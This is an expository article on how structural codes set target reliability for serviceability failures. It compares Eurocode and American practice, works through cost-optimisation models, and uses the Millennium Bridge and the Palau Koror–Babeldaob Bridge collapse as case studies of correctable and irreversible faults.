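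This is nearly the reasoning behind the JCSS criteria, but it is not yet the Eurocode scheme because both cases still use a frequent value, defined differently for each. The addendum allows the acceptable rate of crossing to vary "within very wide limits", with economic considerations expected to determine it in many cases. A committee worried about cracks could therefore choose a very rare load, much like a characteristic value, but was not required to do so.

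By 1998, ISO had formally defined reversible and irreversible limit states, but it still allowed the frequent value to be based on either time or frequency. EN 1990 (2002) then assigned the characteristic combination to irreversible limit states and the frequent combination to reversible ones. Cracking moved from the frequent value to the full characteristic load, while vibration and temporary sag kept the lighter frequent value. Engineers may have linked the combinations to reversibility some years earlier, since EN 1990 replaced a European prestandard from 1994.

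### What the United States does instead

American guidance still divides effects mainly into short-term and long-term. This guidance appears in *Serviceability Considerations*, a non-mandatory appendix to the loading standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). According to Ellingwood, many designers and building officials doubted whether serviceability belonged in codes at all, because it generally concerns a building's economics more than public safety.

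ASCE advises designers to use service loads, the loads that act on a structure at an arbitrary moment. For most sag checks, it recommends a combined load with a 5% chance of being exceeded in any one year. The usual combination for short-term effects is the permanent load plus the full imposed load, which is 7.0 kN/m² on the office floor. For creep and other long-term or permanent effects, it is the permanent load plus half the imposed load, which is 5.5 kN/m² on the same floor.

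| Effect on the office floor | Eurocode (kN/m²) | United States (kN/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked partition | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Temporary sag | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Creep | 4.9 | 5.5 |

The American list of short-term effects includes both unsightly sag and "reparable cracking or other damage to interior finishes". Designers therefore use the same load to check for a repairable crack as for a sag that disappears by itself, whereas the Eurocode uses a lighter load for the temporary sag.

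The contrast is larger for snow and wind. For a roof's short-term sag, ASCE uses the snow load that returns once in twenty years, which averages 80% of the fifty-year load, while the Eurocode's frequent value for lowland snow is 20%. For sideways sway, some American designers use a ten-year wind, which the 2005 edition of the American standard approximated as 70% of the fifty-year pressure in regions without hurricanes. The Eurocode's frequent value for wind is also 20%. The limits on sag and sway differ too, and a heavy load with a generous limit can require the same beam as a light load with a strict one, so American buildings are not necessarily three or four times stiffer.

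American engineers can still guard more carefully against lasting damage, but they do so case by case. ASCE notes that some designers use a fifty-year or hundred-year wind to check buildings that are more sensitive to sway, and calls the choice a matter of engineering judgement, to be made with the owner. Galambos and Ellingwood's *Serviceability Limit States* (1986), which ASCE cites for its method of deriving load combinations, also based its recommended load levels on whether a structure is sensitive to deflection. A building with brittle cladding, where excessive sway leaves cracks, would presumably count as sensitive.

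The recommended loads have become heavier since the 1980s. Ellingwood suggested a load with a 10% yearly chance of being exceeded. For sag and local cracking, this meant the permanent load plus 80% of the imposed load, or 6.4 kN/m² on the office floor. Such a load is exceeded about once in ten years, as often as the limit in the first example, and is almost certain to be exceeded within fifty years. With ASCE's 5% yearly chance, the fifty-year chance is still 92%. Designing a floor to only just meet its limit under either load would therefore do little to prevent a first exceedance, which is the one that matters for a crack.

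## Why does a smaller, repairable loss justify a higher failure probability?

An owner pays for a stiffer floor during construction, but pays for a failure only if one occurs later. Extra stiffness is worth buying as long as it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the loss multiplied by the drop in its probability. Each further increase in stiffness prevents less expected loss than the one before but costs roughly the same. Eventually the next increase costs as much as it saves, and going further would waste money. When the potential loss is smaller, the owner reaches that point at a lower stiffness, which leaves a higher probability of failure.

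*Economic Optimal Design of Vertical Breakwaters* (Voortman, Kuijper and Vrijling, 1998) credits the mathematician van Dantzig with first setting a safety level this way, in 1956, for the dike that protects the central Netherlands. Structural codes now use the same reasoning. According to *Risk-based infrastructure design and assessment* (Viljoen, 2021), target reliabilities are chosen to reach the economic optimum, and society's safety requirements set a lower bound.

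### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and it is much simpler than those behind the codes. Suppose each unit of β costs the same amount, c, and a failure costs L. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), so the total to minimise is

cβ + LΦ(−β)

Raising β slightly adds cost at the rate c and reduces the expected loss at the rate Lφ(β), where φ(β) is the height of the bell curve at β. The two rates balance when

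c = Lφ(β), or L/c = 1/φ(β)

For the partition on the eight-metre floor, raising β by one unit means reducing the expected sag by 4 mm. Suppose that reduction costs €1,000 and a cracked wall costs €7,700. Raising β from 1.4 to 1.5 then costs €100 and cuts the chance of a crack from 8.1% to 6.7%, which saves €107 on average. Raising it further to 1.6 costs another €100 but saves only €92, so the owner should stop at about 1.5.

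The same condition shows how large a loss would justify each of the codes' targets.

| Target β | Probability of failure | Loss that justifies it (L/c) | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.3c |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 7.7 | 0.5c |
| 2.3 | 1.1% | 35 | 0.4c |
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 310 | 0.3c |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 3,400 | 0.25c |

If safety costs the same in each case, lasting damage need only cost about three times as much as a reversible exceedance to justify raising the target reliability index from 0 to 1.5. A collapse has to cost about 440 times as much as lasting damage to justify an index of 3.8. In the last column, the expected loss changes far less than the loss from a failure, because a larger loss justifies a nearly proportional cut in the probability of failure.

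The bell curve peaks at 0.399, at β = 0. If L is less than 2.5 times c, raising β above 0 therefore always costs more than it saves. With a loss of €2,000, for example, raising β from 0 to 0.1 costs €100 and saves about €80.

A target of 0 lies exactly on the edge of this region, and a loss only 20% larger would already justify a β of 0.6. It therefore makes more sense to read the code value of 0 as advice not to spend money on preventing the exceedance than as a finely judged optimum. (Taken literally, the model would favour even less stiffness, but a real floor gets some anyway from the material it needs for strength.)

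The best β depends as much on the cost of added safety as on the size of the loss. In the partition example, one unit of β is one standard deviation of the sag. If engineers could predict sag twice as accurately, each unit would cost about half as much, and the best β would rise from 1.5 to 1.9. JCSS similarly recommends a higher target for collapse where loads and strengths vary by less than 10%, and a lower one where they vary by more than 40%.

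Adding safety to a finished building is also much more expensive than including it in the design, by an order of magnitude according to Viljoen. If c rises to €10,000, the €7,700 wall no longer justifies any stiffening, but a collapse that costs €3.4 million still justifies a β of about 3.1.

### Rackwitz's model

Rüdiger Rackwitz, an engineer in Munich, published a fuller model in 2000, and many standards use target reliabilities derived from it. Way, de Koker and Viljoen (2022), in *Effect of decision parameter efficiency on target reliability*, restate it in a form that is equivalent to this:

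Total cost = C + U·p₁/γ + (C + A)·ω/γ + (C + H)·p₂/γ

- C is the cost of building. Part of it is fixed, and the rest grows with a design parameter such as the amount of steel.
- U is the loss from a serviceability failure, and p₁ is its yearly probability.
- A is the extra cost when a building becomes obsolete, and ω is the yearly rate at which that happens.
- H is the loss from a collapse on top of the cost of rebuilding, and p₂ is its yearly probability.
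- γ is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less than immediate ones.

Dividing a constant yearly cost by γ gives its total value today. At the 3.5% rate that Way and colleagues use, €1 a year for ever is worth about €29 now. An owner who accepts the JCSS yearly target of 1.7 for irreversible serviceability, or a 4.5% chance of failure each year, therefore expects to pay about 1.3 times U in today's money. With the usual JCSS collapse target of 4.2, the expected cost is about 0.04% of the cost of one collapse.

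The formula spreads failures evenly over time, but many come early where lasting properties dominate, as the bridge calculation showed. *Risk-based target reliability indices for quay walls* (Roubos, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of dams, where many failures happen when the reservoir first fills. Early failures cost more in today's money because owners discount them less. At a 3.5% discount rate, repairing a wall that cracks in its fifth year costs 84% of the repair bill in today's money, compared with an average of 47% for cracks spread evenly over fifty years. A partition threatened by creep should therefore have somewhat more protection than the formula implies.

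Obsolescence has the opposite effect. At the assumed rate of 2% a year, owners replace a building about once in fifty years because it is no longer useful, and they pay for the extra material again each time. In Köhler, in *Target Reliability II*, a lecture for a JCSS course, the two rates appear as a sum. Apart from a small correction for rebuilding, the best design satisfies

(γ + ω) × cost of the next step = loss × drop in yearly failure probability

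This is the simple model in yearly terms. A step that costs €1,000 has to prevent expected losses of at least €55 a year.

The losses on the right-hand side differ greatly. A serviceability failure costs only U, because the structure is still standing, while a collapse costs a whole new building plus H. The JCSS target of 1.7 is optimal if U is about 0.4% of the initial building cost, or €37,000 on a €10 million building, using Way and colleagues' middle value for the cost of safety and ignoring any benefit against collapse. For collapse, Way and colleagues treat a loss equal to the whole initial cost as small and one of 7.5 times that cost as large.

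These figures are implied by the model rather than measured by committees. *Basis of serviceability limit state target reliability* (Way, McLeod and Viljoen, 2023) describes the costs behind the targets of 0 and 1.5 as "at best qualitatively defined".

In the generic version of the model, the same design parameter protects against both kinds of failure, and the serviceability β is always about 1 lower than the collapse β. A building with a collapse β of 4.2 would therefore have a serviceability β of about 3.2 at no extra cost. Serviceability becomes a separate spending decision only where it needs more material than strength does, as in long-span floors and water tanks.

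The generic version also assumes that resistance grows in proportion to the design parameter. Way and colleagues found that the best β is up to 0.7 higher for a concrete column that might buckle, because its resistance grows with the fourth power of its diameter. A slab's stiffness grows roughly with the cube of its thickness, so preventing sag probably costs less than the generic version implies.

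Committees cannot repeat this calculation for every wall. Köhler describes code writing as a game against chance, in which the committee chooses one target before it knows which structures people will design with it. A target that is right for the class as a whole can be too strict for a store room and too lax for a gallery with a painted ceiling.

The cost argument justifies the codes' targets only if it includes everyone's losses. Rackwitz (2002), in *Risk acceptability and optimization*, notes that costs differ between owner, builder, user and society, and that owners may use market interest rates while the public should use long-term ones. A discount rate of 7% lowers the optimum from 1.7 to about 1.45. A developer who sells the building before the slab has finished creeping pays for the stiffness but not for the cracked walls, and so has little reason to aim even for 1.45.

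### How repair and reversibility reduce the loss

Like the JCSS targets, Rackwitz's model assumes that owners always repair or rebuild what fails. JCSS calls this the only reasonable policy for almost all structures. Streicher and Rackwitz (2002), in *Structural optimization*, compare this policy with abandoning the structure. They write b for the structure's yearly benefit and λ for its yearly failure rate.

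| After a failure | Net value of the structure |
|---|---|
| Owner gives it up | b/(γ + λ) − C − H·λ/(γ + λ) |
| Owner always rebuilds | b/γ − C − (C + H)·λ/γ |

Rearranging the formulas gives the loss from each failure. An owner who doesn't rebuild loses H plus the future benefits, which are worth b/γ. An owner who rebuilds loses H plus the building cost C. If the building was worth putting up, its future benefits exceed C, so rebuilding is cheaper. For example, a €10 million building that brings in €600,000 a year has future benefits worth about €17 million at a 3.5% discount rate. Rebuilding therefore reduces the loss from about €17 million plus H to €10 million plus H.

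Repair limits a smaller loss in the same way. Suppose a cracked partition lets noise through, and the tenant pays €1,000 a year less in rent. If nobody could repair it, the loss would continue until the building became obsolete and would be worth about €18,200 (€1,000 divided by 5.5%). If a repair costs €7,700, the owner loses at most that amount. If the defect disappears by itself after a month, the loss is €83. With c at €1,000, the simple model gives these results.

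| What follows the exceedance | Loss | Best β | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends by itself after a month | €83 | none worth buying | – |
| The owner repairs the damage | €7,700 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| Nobody can repair the damage | €18,200 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

The owner can also live with the defect, so the loss is the smaller of the repair bill and the cost of tolerating it. For the sloping office floors in Sydney, tolerating the defect was cheaper.

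A reversible loss is small because it is brief, but it grows if the exceedance recurs. A defect that causes the same loss of rent for three months every year costs about €4,500 over the building's life, which is enough to justify a reliability index β of 1.1.

Voortman and colleagues give a larger example, a 6 km breakwater for an imaginary harbour. If waves behind the breakwater grow too high, the port stops working and loses $750,000 a day until the sea calms down. If the breakwater fails structurally, they estimate $555 million in economic damage, plus $9 million and a fifth of the construction cost for structural damage. The port would have to stop for 740 days to lose $555 million. Stopping on one day in a hundred costs about $2.7 million a year, roughly the same as the expected yearly loss from a 1 in 200 annual chance of collapse. Both failures affect the cheapest design, in which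 the limit on waves in the harbour determines the breakwater's height and the strength of the seabed determines its width.

In their rebuilding assumption, Streicher and Rackwitz treat failures as independent, apply the same design rules after each one, and neglect the rebuilding time. By the time a decorator fills a crack, much of the creep has usually happened, so the repaired wall is probably less likely to crack than the new one was. The assumption therefore somewhat overstates the cost of cracks. Rebuilding after a collapse takes far longer than filling a crack, and H has to include the business lost in the meantime.

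Some engineers treat repairable damage as a separate category. *Risk based Optimization and Reliability Levels of Coastal Structures* optimises breakwaters using a "repairable limit state", in which maintenance allows the structure to keep fulfilling its main function.

### Why the minimum for human safety does not apply

Cost optimisation alone could justify a dangerously weak building if safety were expensive enough. JCSS says that the approach works mainly where economic losses dominate, and that its results become controversial where lives are at stake, because the calculation then has to put a monetary value on a life. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, warn that the JCSS collapse targets, which come from monetary optimisation, do not guarantee acceptable life safety. The separate minimum values in ISO's 2015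 standard come from their method.

The minimum comes from what a society can afford to spend on saving lives. Rackwitz calculates this amount from an index that combines income with life expectancy. By his estimate, a 1% gain in life expectancy is worth about 5% of the income available for private use. For a country with $14,500 of such income per person and a life expectancy of 77 years, this comes to about $500,000 for each death averted. Other methods give between $1 million and more than $10 million. Rackwitz considers the higher figures inefficient because the same money could save more lives elsewhere.

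Builders must then keep adding safety at least until the next improvement costs as much as the lives it saves, valued at this rate. The target reliability is the larger of this minimum and the economic optimum. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* applies this rule.

In the simple model, with c at €1,000 and €500,000 for each life, a failure that kills one person on average requires a β of at least 3.25. If a failure kills nobody, there is no minimum β. JCSS defines serviceability failures as those without loss of life or limb, so the economic optimum alone determines their target β.

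That conclusion depends on the definition. With the same figures, the minimum disappears only if fewer than one failure in 200 kills somebody, or fewer than one in 2,000 at €5 million per life. The fatal share is presumably well below both thresholds for a shaking office floor, but it may not be for a hospital stair, where a fall can kill a frail patient.

A large enough economic loss can also justify the usual collapse target, even if nobody is likely to die. Roubos and colleagues cite a Dutch handbook that sets a lifetime β of 3.8 for ordinary quay walls used by seagoing ships, although it rates the danger to life there as negligible and only the risk of economic damage as high.

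### When usefulness is lost gradually

The models so far treat failure as all or nothing, so 17 mm of sag counts as the same loss as 30 mm. That is reasonable for collapse but not for most serviceability problems. Holický (2010), in *Fuzzy probabilistic models for structural serviceability*, gives the example of office vibration, where no single level of acceleration separates a satisfactory floor from an unsatisfactory one. He therefore assumes that the structure loses its usefulness steadily between a lower and an upper limit. He then weights the probability of each condition by the share of usefulness lost, and calls the result a fuzzy probability of failure.

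Suppose damage to the partition begins at 12 mm of sag and is complete at 24 mm, instead of all occurring at 16 mm. With an expected sag of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm, there is a 31% chance of some damage, but when damage occurs it averages only about a fifth of the full loss. The expected loss is 6.6% of the full amount, almost the same as the 6.7% for the single limit at 16 mm.

Counting every sag above 12 mm as a failure would give this floor a β of only 0.5, although its expected loss is no greater than before. Frequent exceedance is therefore easier to accept when the limit marks the first sign of trouble, because most exceedances are slight. With a full loss of €7,700, the best expected sag also rises from 10 to about 11 mm.

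Holický applies the method to cracks in a round concrete water tank, 28 m across and 7 m high. He assumes the tank begins to lose its usefulness when cracks are 0.05 mm wide and has lost it completely at 0.2 mm. Keeping the fuzzy probability of failure to 5% requires 2.3 to 3.2 times as much reinforcing steel as the tank needs for strength, depending on bar thickness.

Whether that steel is worth buying depends on the cost of failure. If a failure costs no more than the steel needed for strength, the cheapest design adds none, and β is about 0. If it costs a thousand times as much, the cheapest design uses about four times the steel, and β reaches 3.5. Holický notes that this is in the range codes commonly recommend for ultimate limit states, even though the tank is in no danger of collapse. The calculation assumes a steady loss between the two limits, and he asks for more research on what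 excessive cracking actually costs. Because the target depends on the cost of failure and not on whether it is classed as a serviceability failure, a tank should have a high target if leaks would be ruinously expensive, but not if it can leak a little without much harm.

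## What makes a failure correctable, and when does correction fail?

Fatigue is the gradual damage that repeated loading does to metal. A growing fatigue crack in a steel bridge can end in collapse, yet engineers may sometimes give it the same target reliability as a cracked partition. For ordinary structures, Holický and colleagues recommend a lifetime β for fatigue of 1.5 to 3.8, the same range as in EN 1990. The choice depends on how easy the cracks are to find and repair, and on how much damage the structure tolerates. ISO's 1998 standard had a narrower range, 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the possibility of inspection.

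### Cracks that inspectors can find

Raising the reliability index β from 1.5, the target for lasting serviceability damage, to 3.8, the target for collapse, makes failure about 900 times rarer. Correctability can therefore matter as much as the difference between these two kinds of failure.

The low target makes sense only if something else stops most cracks from causing a collapse. Suppose a joint designed for a β of 1.5 has a 6.7% chance of developing a dangerous crack. To keep the chance of collapse at 0.007%, inspection and the structure's tolerance of damage must together keep all but one in 900 of these cracks from causing a collapse. For example, inspectors might miss one crack in 30, and the structure might survive 29 of every 30 they miss.

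Extra inspections help less when they tend to miss the same cracks. If each inspection finds nine cracks in ten, three independent inspections will miss only one crack in a thousand. But a bracket may hide a crack from all three, and then the second and third add almost no chance of finding it.

Designers apply this grading through safety factors. Under the 2005 edition of Eurocode 3, which covers steel structures, they divide a joint's fatigue strength by a recommended factor of 1.0 to 1.35. The factor is lowest for minor joints in structures that tolerate damage and have a planned inspection programme, and highest for critical joints that must last without one. Fatigue life falls roughly with the cube of the stress, so a factor of 1.35 on strength divides the calculated life by about 2.5.

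Offshore engineers multiply a platform's intended life by a "design fatigue factor" to get the calculated fatigue life each joint needs. In the Norwegian standard NORSOK N-004, the factor ranges from 1 to 10. On a platform meant to last 20 years, a critical joint that inspectors can't reach needs a calculated life of 200 years, while an equally critical joint that they can reach above the waves needs 40. Access therefore changes the requirement fivefold for critical joints. The consequences of failure change it about threefold for an inaccessible joint and twofold for one above the waves.

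### Small loads that add up

Engineers usually estimate fatigue with Miner's rule, which adds up the share of a joint's life that each load uses:

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of stress swings of a given size, and Nᵢ is the number of swings of that size that would break the joint on their own. The joint fails when D reaches about 1. De Vries and colleagues treat that threshold as uncertain, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

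Suppose a welded joint can take two million stress swings of 80 megapascals (MPa). The Eurocode's curve then gives these results for an invented mix of traffic.

| Stress swing | Lorries a year | Lorries needed to break the joint | Life used each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MPa | 10,000 | 2 million | 0.5% |
| 40 MPa | 500,000 | 35 million | 1.4% |

The joint lasts about 52 years. Each lighter lorry does a seventeenth of the damage of a heavy one, but together the lighter lorries use up nearly three times as much of the joint's life as the heavy ones. But on the same curve, stress swings below about 32 MPa count as harmless for this joint, no matter how many there are.

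Fatigue damage is also easier to correct because it develops slowly. De Vries and colleagues simulated steel bridges that nobody inspects, with a fatigue reliability index (β) of 3.8 over fifty years. Their reliability started high and fell as damage built up, to a minimum yearly β of about 4.3. The concrete bridge in the same study reached a similar minimum in its first year. Inspectors usually have decades to find a fatigue crack, but a beam that was too weak from the start may fail before anyone has reason to check it.

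Reversible movements can also permanently damage whatever is attached to the structure. On the eight-metre office floor, if creep used up 14 mm of the partition's 16 mm limit, the partition would stay intact in ordinary use but crack the first time a full office briefly added another 3 mm.

A rigid pipe has the same problem if one end is fixed to a floor that moves and the other to a wall that does not. It can break after one large movement or wear out after many small ones. If a pipe joint can take 10,000 bends and the floor bends it twenty times a day, it will begin to leak after about 500 days, even if the floor never exceeds its limit. A designer who treats a movement as reversible therefore has to check the fittings as well as the floor.

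### Failures that give warning

JCSS and ISO's 1998 standard both call for higher reliability where a collapse would come without warning. JCSS distinguishes brittle failures, in which the material snaps, from ductile ones, in which it stretches or bends first. It further divides ductile failures by whether the material gains reserve strength as it stretches, as some steel does.

JCSS gives no separate targets for these types and treats suddenness as one of the consequences of failure. If a designer moved a sudden failure up one class, from "moderate" to "large" consequences, the usual yearly β would rise from 4.2 to 4.4 and the accepted probability would roughly halve. This change is much smaller than the 900-fold range for fatigue. A plausible reason is that a warning just before a collapse gives people time to leave but seldom time to make repairs, while a slowly growing crack can give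 them time for both.

### Structures already in use

Codes usually set lower requirements for existing structures than for new designs, mainly because strengthening is so expensive. Holický and colleagues recommend two levels for existing structures. The owner has to upgrade a structure that falls below the lower level, which usually depends on human safety. The higher level sets how far an upgrade should go and is close to the target for a new design. De Vries and colleagues give the Dutch values, shown here for the middle consequence class where wind is not the main load.

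| Decision | β | Period | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build new (Eurocode) | 3.8 | 50 years | 0.007% |
| Renovate | 3.3 | 15 years | 0.05% |
| Keep in use | 2.5 | 15 years | 0.6% |

A Dutch owner may therefore keep using a building whose chance of collapse is nearly ninety times the target for a new one, even though that chance is measured over less than a third of the time. The minimum safety level comes from a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk to any one person.

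JCSS gives no general serviceability rules for existing structures, because the requirements depend on how the structure performs and what people use it for. CEN's March 2024 draft on existing structures allows engineers to omit the serviceability check where appropriate. They may still need the check if the use is changing, if there is already a problem, or if the safety calculation relies on a serviceability limit. Omitting it seems reasonable for an ordinary sagging floor, since people who have worked on the floor for twenty years know whether the sag bothers them.

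Inspection is harder to omit because the draft requires engineers to establish the structure's present condition, including any damage and continuing deterioration. The draft counts repeated loads that cause fatigue as deterioration. If the risk calls for immediate action, engineers should agree on measures and carry them out "without undue delay". When judging that risk, they can consider whether some damage might be hidden.

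According to JCSS, inspection adds to the cost of safety, which favours a lower reliability target, but it also reduces uncertainty, which makes a higher target cheaper to reach. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists further inspection as a separate decision, alongside repair and demolition.

### What correction requires

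A failure can be corrected only if someone detects it, there is time to repair it, and somebody will pay for the repair at a bearable cost. Someone must also be able to reach the fault and repair it without creating a worse one. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Two well-known bridges met these conditions to very different degrees. One had a reversible fault and the other an irreversible one.

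### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge opened to pedestrians on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, as many as 2,000 at once, and it began to sway from side to side. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, reports that the sway died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The exceedance was therefore reversible. Even so, the bridge closed on 12 June and did not reopen until February 2002, according to London Museum's *London's Millennium Bridge*.

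Accounts of how far the bridge moved differ. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* gives 100 mm to either side and calls the movement entirely safe, while Arthur (2000), in *Engineers can fix the wobbly bridge for £5m*, put it at about one metre. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, list peak accelerations of 1.86 to 2.45 m/s². These help to settle which figure is right, because the amplitude of a steady sway is its peak acceleration divided by (2πf)², where f is the number of cycles per second.

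The higher peak acceleration corresponds to a displacement of about 100 mm on the south span, which swayed at 0.77 cycles a second, and would correspond to about 260 mm on the centre span, which swayed at 0.49 cycles a second. Swaying a metre to each side on the centre span would have required an acceleration close to that of gravity, so Arup's figure is far more plausible.

The crowd noticed the fault at once, but there had been little to notice beforehand. Arup's tests, which began on the bridge in July 2000 with 100 people, showed that each walker pushed sideways with an average force proportional to the speed of the deck's movement. Walkers therefore fed energy into the sway, the opposite of what damping does. Belykh and colleagues write the total damping as

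c = c₀ + Nσ

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping, N is the number of walkers, and σ is each walker's average contribution, which is usually negative. When N reaches −c₀/σ, the total falls to zero and the sway starts to grow. If each walker cancelled 1/150 of the bridge's damping, for example, 140 people would cross without trouble but 160 would set it swaying.

Ingenia concludes that good performance under smaller crowds does not predict performance under larger ones. CEN's draft allows engineers to judge an existing structure partly by its past performance, but that record is useful only if it includes loads as demanding as those to come.

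The other conditions were easier to meet. The sway limited itself because people who could no longer walk normally stopped and held the rails. Closing the bridge gave the engineers as much time as they needed, and they could reach the underside of the deck. Preventing the sway by stiffening alone would have required making the bridge about ten times stiffer, so they added damping instead. They installed 37 viscous dampers, which work much like the shock absorbers on a car, and designed them for two people per square metre, or about 2,600 people on the whole deck, more than were on it on the opening day.

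The repair worked even though engineers still disagree about how the sway began. Ingenia attributes it to people falling into step with the bridge. Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers who are out of step with one another can start the sway, and that they fall into step later, if at all. They found little evidence of synchronised footsteps in reports on about thirty bridges. On either account, more damping lets the bridge carry more people, so the engineers did not have to settle the question first.

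Payment took longer to arrange. The failure was reversible, but correcting it was estimated to cost £5 million, on a bridge that had cost £18 million. In November 2000, Arthur reported that none of the possible payers, including the designers and the public bodies on each side of the river, had volunteered. Arup eventually paid much of the cost, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Arup has pay for wobbly London bridge* (2002). The organisers had hoped for four million crossings in the first year, and at that rate the closure prevented more than six million.

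A similar sway can do worse harm if the crowd panics. Belykh and colleagues list a bridge over the Bassac River in Cambodia, where swaying under more than 7,000 people in 2010 caused a panic and a stampede that killed hundreds. They also describe a bouncing footbridge in Brooklyn's Squibb Park, which cost $3.9 million. It reopened in 2017 after $2.5 million in repairs, but the city demolished it two years later amid doubts about its structural integrity.

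### The Koror–Babeldaob Bridge

A bridge between the two main islands of Palau, a small Pacific nation, carried traffic, water and electricity. Builders completed it in April 1977 for $5.2 million. Two concrete arms extended from the banks and met at a hinge, forming a span of about 240 metres, then a world record for this kind of bridge. Bažant, Yu and Li (2009) report in *Excessive Long-Time Deflections of Prestressed Box Girders* that the designers expected the middle to settle 0.76 to 0.88 m below its planned level. After 18 years it was 1.61 m below, and 1.39 m of this had developed since construction ended.

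The sag was irreversible, and people noticed it well before the collapse. By 1990 it made driving uncomfortable, the bridge vibrated after each vehicle passed, and the road surface was wearing out. According to Burgoyne and Scantlebury's *Why did Palau Bridge collapse?* (2006), a Japanese team and an American team of experts studied the bridge and judged it safe, although the sag could grow by another 0.9 m over a century. Both teams considered the excessive sag unexplainable, according to a summary of a book on the bridge published by IABSE, an international association of structural engineers.

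Palau decided to repair the bridge. In 1996, contractors closed the hinge to join the two arms into one continuous beam. They added eight steel cables inside it, tensioned to a total of 36 meganewtons (the weight of about 3,700 tonnes), and used jacks to push the arms apart at the middle with a force of 31 meganewtons. The cables were meant to remove only 0.3 m of the sag. Lightweight blocks under a new road surface would hide much of the rest.

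An earlier plan kept the arms separate. Burgoyne and Scantlebury say the designers joined them late in the process, apparently to save money, because this halved the number of anchorages the cables needed.

The structural work ended in July and the resurfacing in mid-August. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bridge Collapse Rips a Tiny, New Pacific Nation* reports that the renovation cost $2 million and that the government said the bridge would "last 100 years". The bridge collapsed on 26 September, in good weather and with almost no traffic, killing two people and injuring four. Witnesses had heard popping and falling concrete for about half an hour beforehand. That might have been enough time to clear the bridge, but it was too late to save it.

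There are two main explanations, and both begin in the top slab of the beam near one of the main piers.

*Koror-Babeldaob Bridge*, by WJE, one of the firms that investigated for Palau, attributes the collapse to the closing of the hinge. This substantially increased the compression in the slab, which then varied daily with the temperature. The estimated stresses were within normal limits, but the slab split into layers because its steel bars were close together and no vertical reinforcement held the concrete between them. *Collapse of the Koror-Babeldaob Bridge* (2008), which summarises the same investigation, also concludes that the slab failed in compression.

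Burgoyne and Scantlebury consider the resurfacing a more likely cause. They calculated that the added cables had very little effect on the forces at the failure point. The jacks had a larger effect there, but it was similar to that of the prestress the bridge had already lost. Joining the arms would have shifted forces through creep, but only about 1% of that shift could have happened in the ninety days before the collapse.

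After ruling out these causes, they were left with the resurfacing, during which workers had broken away up to 50 mm of the old surface. They suggest that this damaged the concrete around a crowded anchorage, which then gave way over several weeks. If so, the bridge had been vulnerable to accidental damage throughout its life.

Neither account is conclusive. WJE's team could instrument the remains and examine them underwater, but it worked for the side suing the repairers. Burgoyne and Scantlebury were independent but had only public information, and they admit their conclusions may be wrong. They assumed that the original steel had lost 25% of its prestress, but measurements that Bažant and colleagues later obtained showed an average loss of about 50%. WJE says corrosion may have contributed, whereas Bažant and colleagues report no significant corrosion of the steel.

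Bažant and colleagues blame the added prestress for the collapse but leave the mechanism for a later article. The accounts still agree on what matters most for correctability, that the slab was fragile and the 1996 work brought the bridge down. The danger came from a fragile part buried in concrete rather than from the visible sag, and nobody had identified that part as a danger before work began.

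Palau had years to act and money for the repair, so it met the other conditions, but the repair itself failed. The collapse cut off water and electricity to thousands of people. By early December, emergency transport alone had cost about as much as the renovation, and the legislature had authorised $3.8 million for a temporary bridge. Palau later sued a dozen companies for more than $100 million (Eastly, 1997, *Palau sues firms involved in K-B bridge project*). If a collapse costs $100 million, a 2% chance that a repair will cause one adds $2 million to the repair's expected cost, which would have doubled it in Palau's case.

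The dispute also slowed correction elsewhere. The technical records stayed closed until January 2008, when Palau's attorney general released them after 47 experts campaigned for access. Burgoyne and Scantlebury contrast this with aviation, where international law requires investigators to publish their reports even on minor mishaps. Engineers had similarly failed to publicise earlier cases of bridges swaying sideways under crowds, including one in Auckland in 1975, so few designers knew of the problem when London built its footbridge.

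Palau might have done better to live with the sag, as the owner of the Sydney offices did, and both expert reviews had found the bridge safe. But the road surface was wearing out and would eventually have needed replacing. Resurfacing alone could have destroyed the bridge if Burgoyne and Scantlebury are right, but if WJE is right, the bridge would probably have survived it as long as nobody closed the hinge.

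## Are the serviceability targets well founded, and do structures meet them?

A committee can justify a target reliability in two ways. It can calculate which β costs least overall, or calculate the β of past designs that people found acceptable and adopt that value (back-calibration). *Target reliability of concrete structures governed by serviceability limit state design* (Van Nierop, 2018), a Stellenbosch University thesis, reports that committees have used both methods to set targets for collapse, but that it is unclear how ISO obtained its target of 1.5 for irreversible serviceability.

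In 2023, Way and colleagues raised the same doubt about both serviceability targets, because the literature describes the costs behind them only in words. In the simple cost model, the loss that justifies a β of 2.3 is fourteen times as large as the loss that justifies a β of 0, and a phrase such as "some consequences" could describe either.

The collapse targets have a milder form of the same weakness. According to slides from a 2025 JCSS course, the targets' consequence and cost classes are coarse, in keeping with the available information, and assigning a structure to a class is difficult.

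Specialists even disagree about the period the serviceability targets cover. Holický and colleagues treat the β values of 0 and 1.5 as lifetime targets, but Honfi's doctoral thesis, *Design for serviceability* (Lund University, 2013), gives them as yearly targets. The lifetime reading is much more plausible, because a yearly β of 1.5 could make lasting damage almost certain over fifty years.

### Would a cost calculation give 1.5?

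The target β of 1.5 could still be a good one even though its origin is obscure. Van Nierop tested it by calculating the best β for a wide range of serviceability problems. The method treats the limit as exactly known, assigns all the uncertainty to the effect, such as the sag or the crack width, and searches for the design with the lowest total cost.

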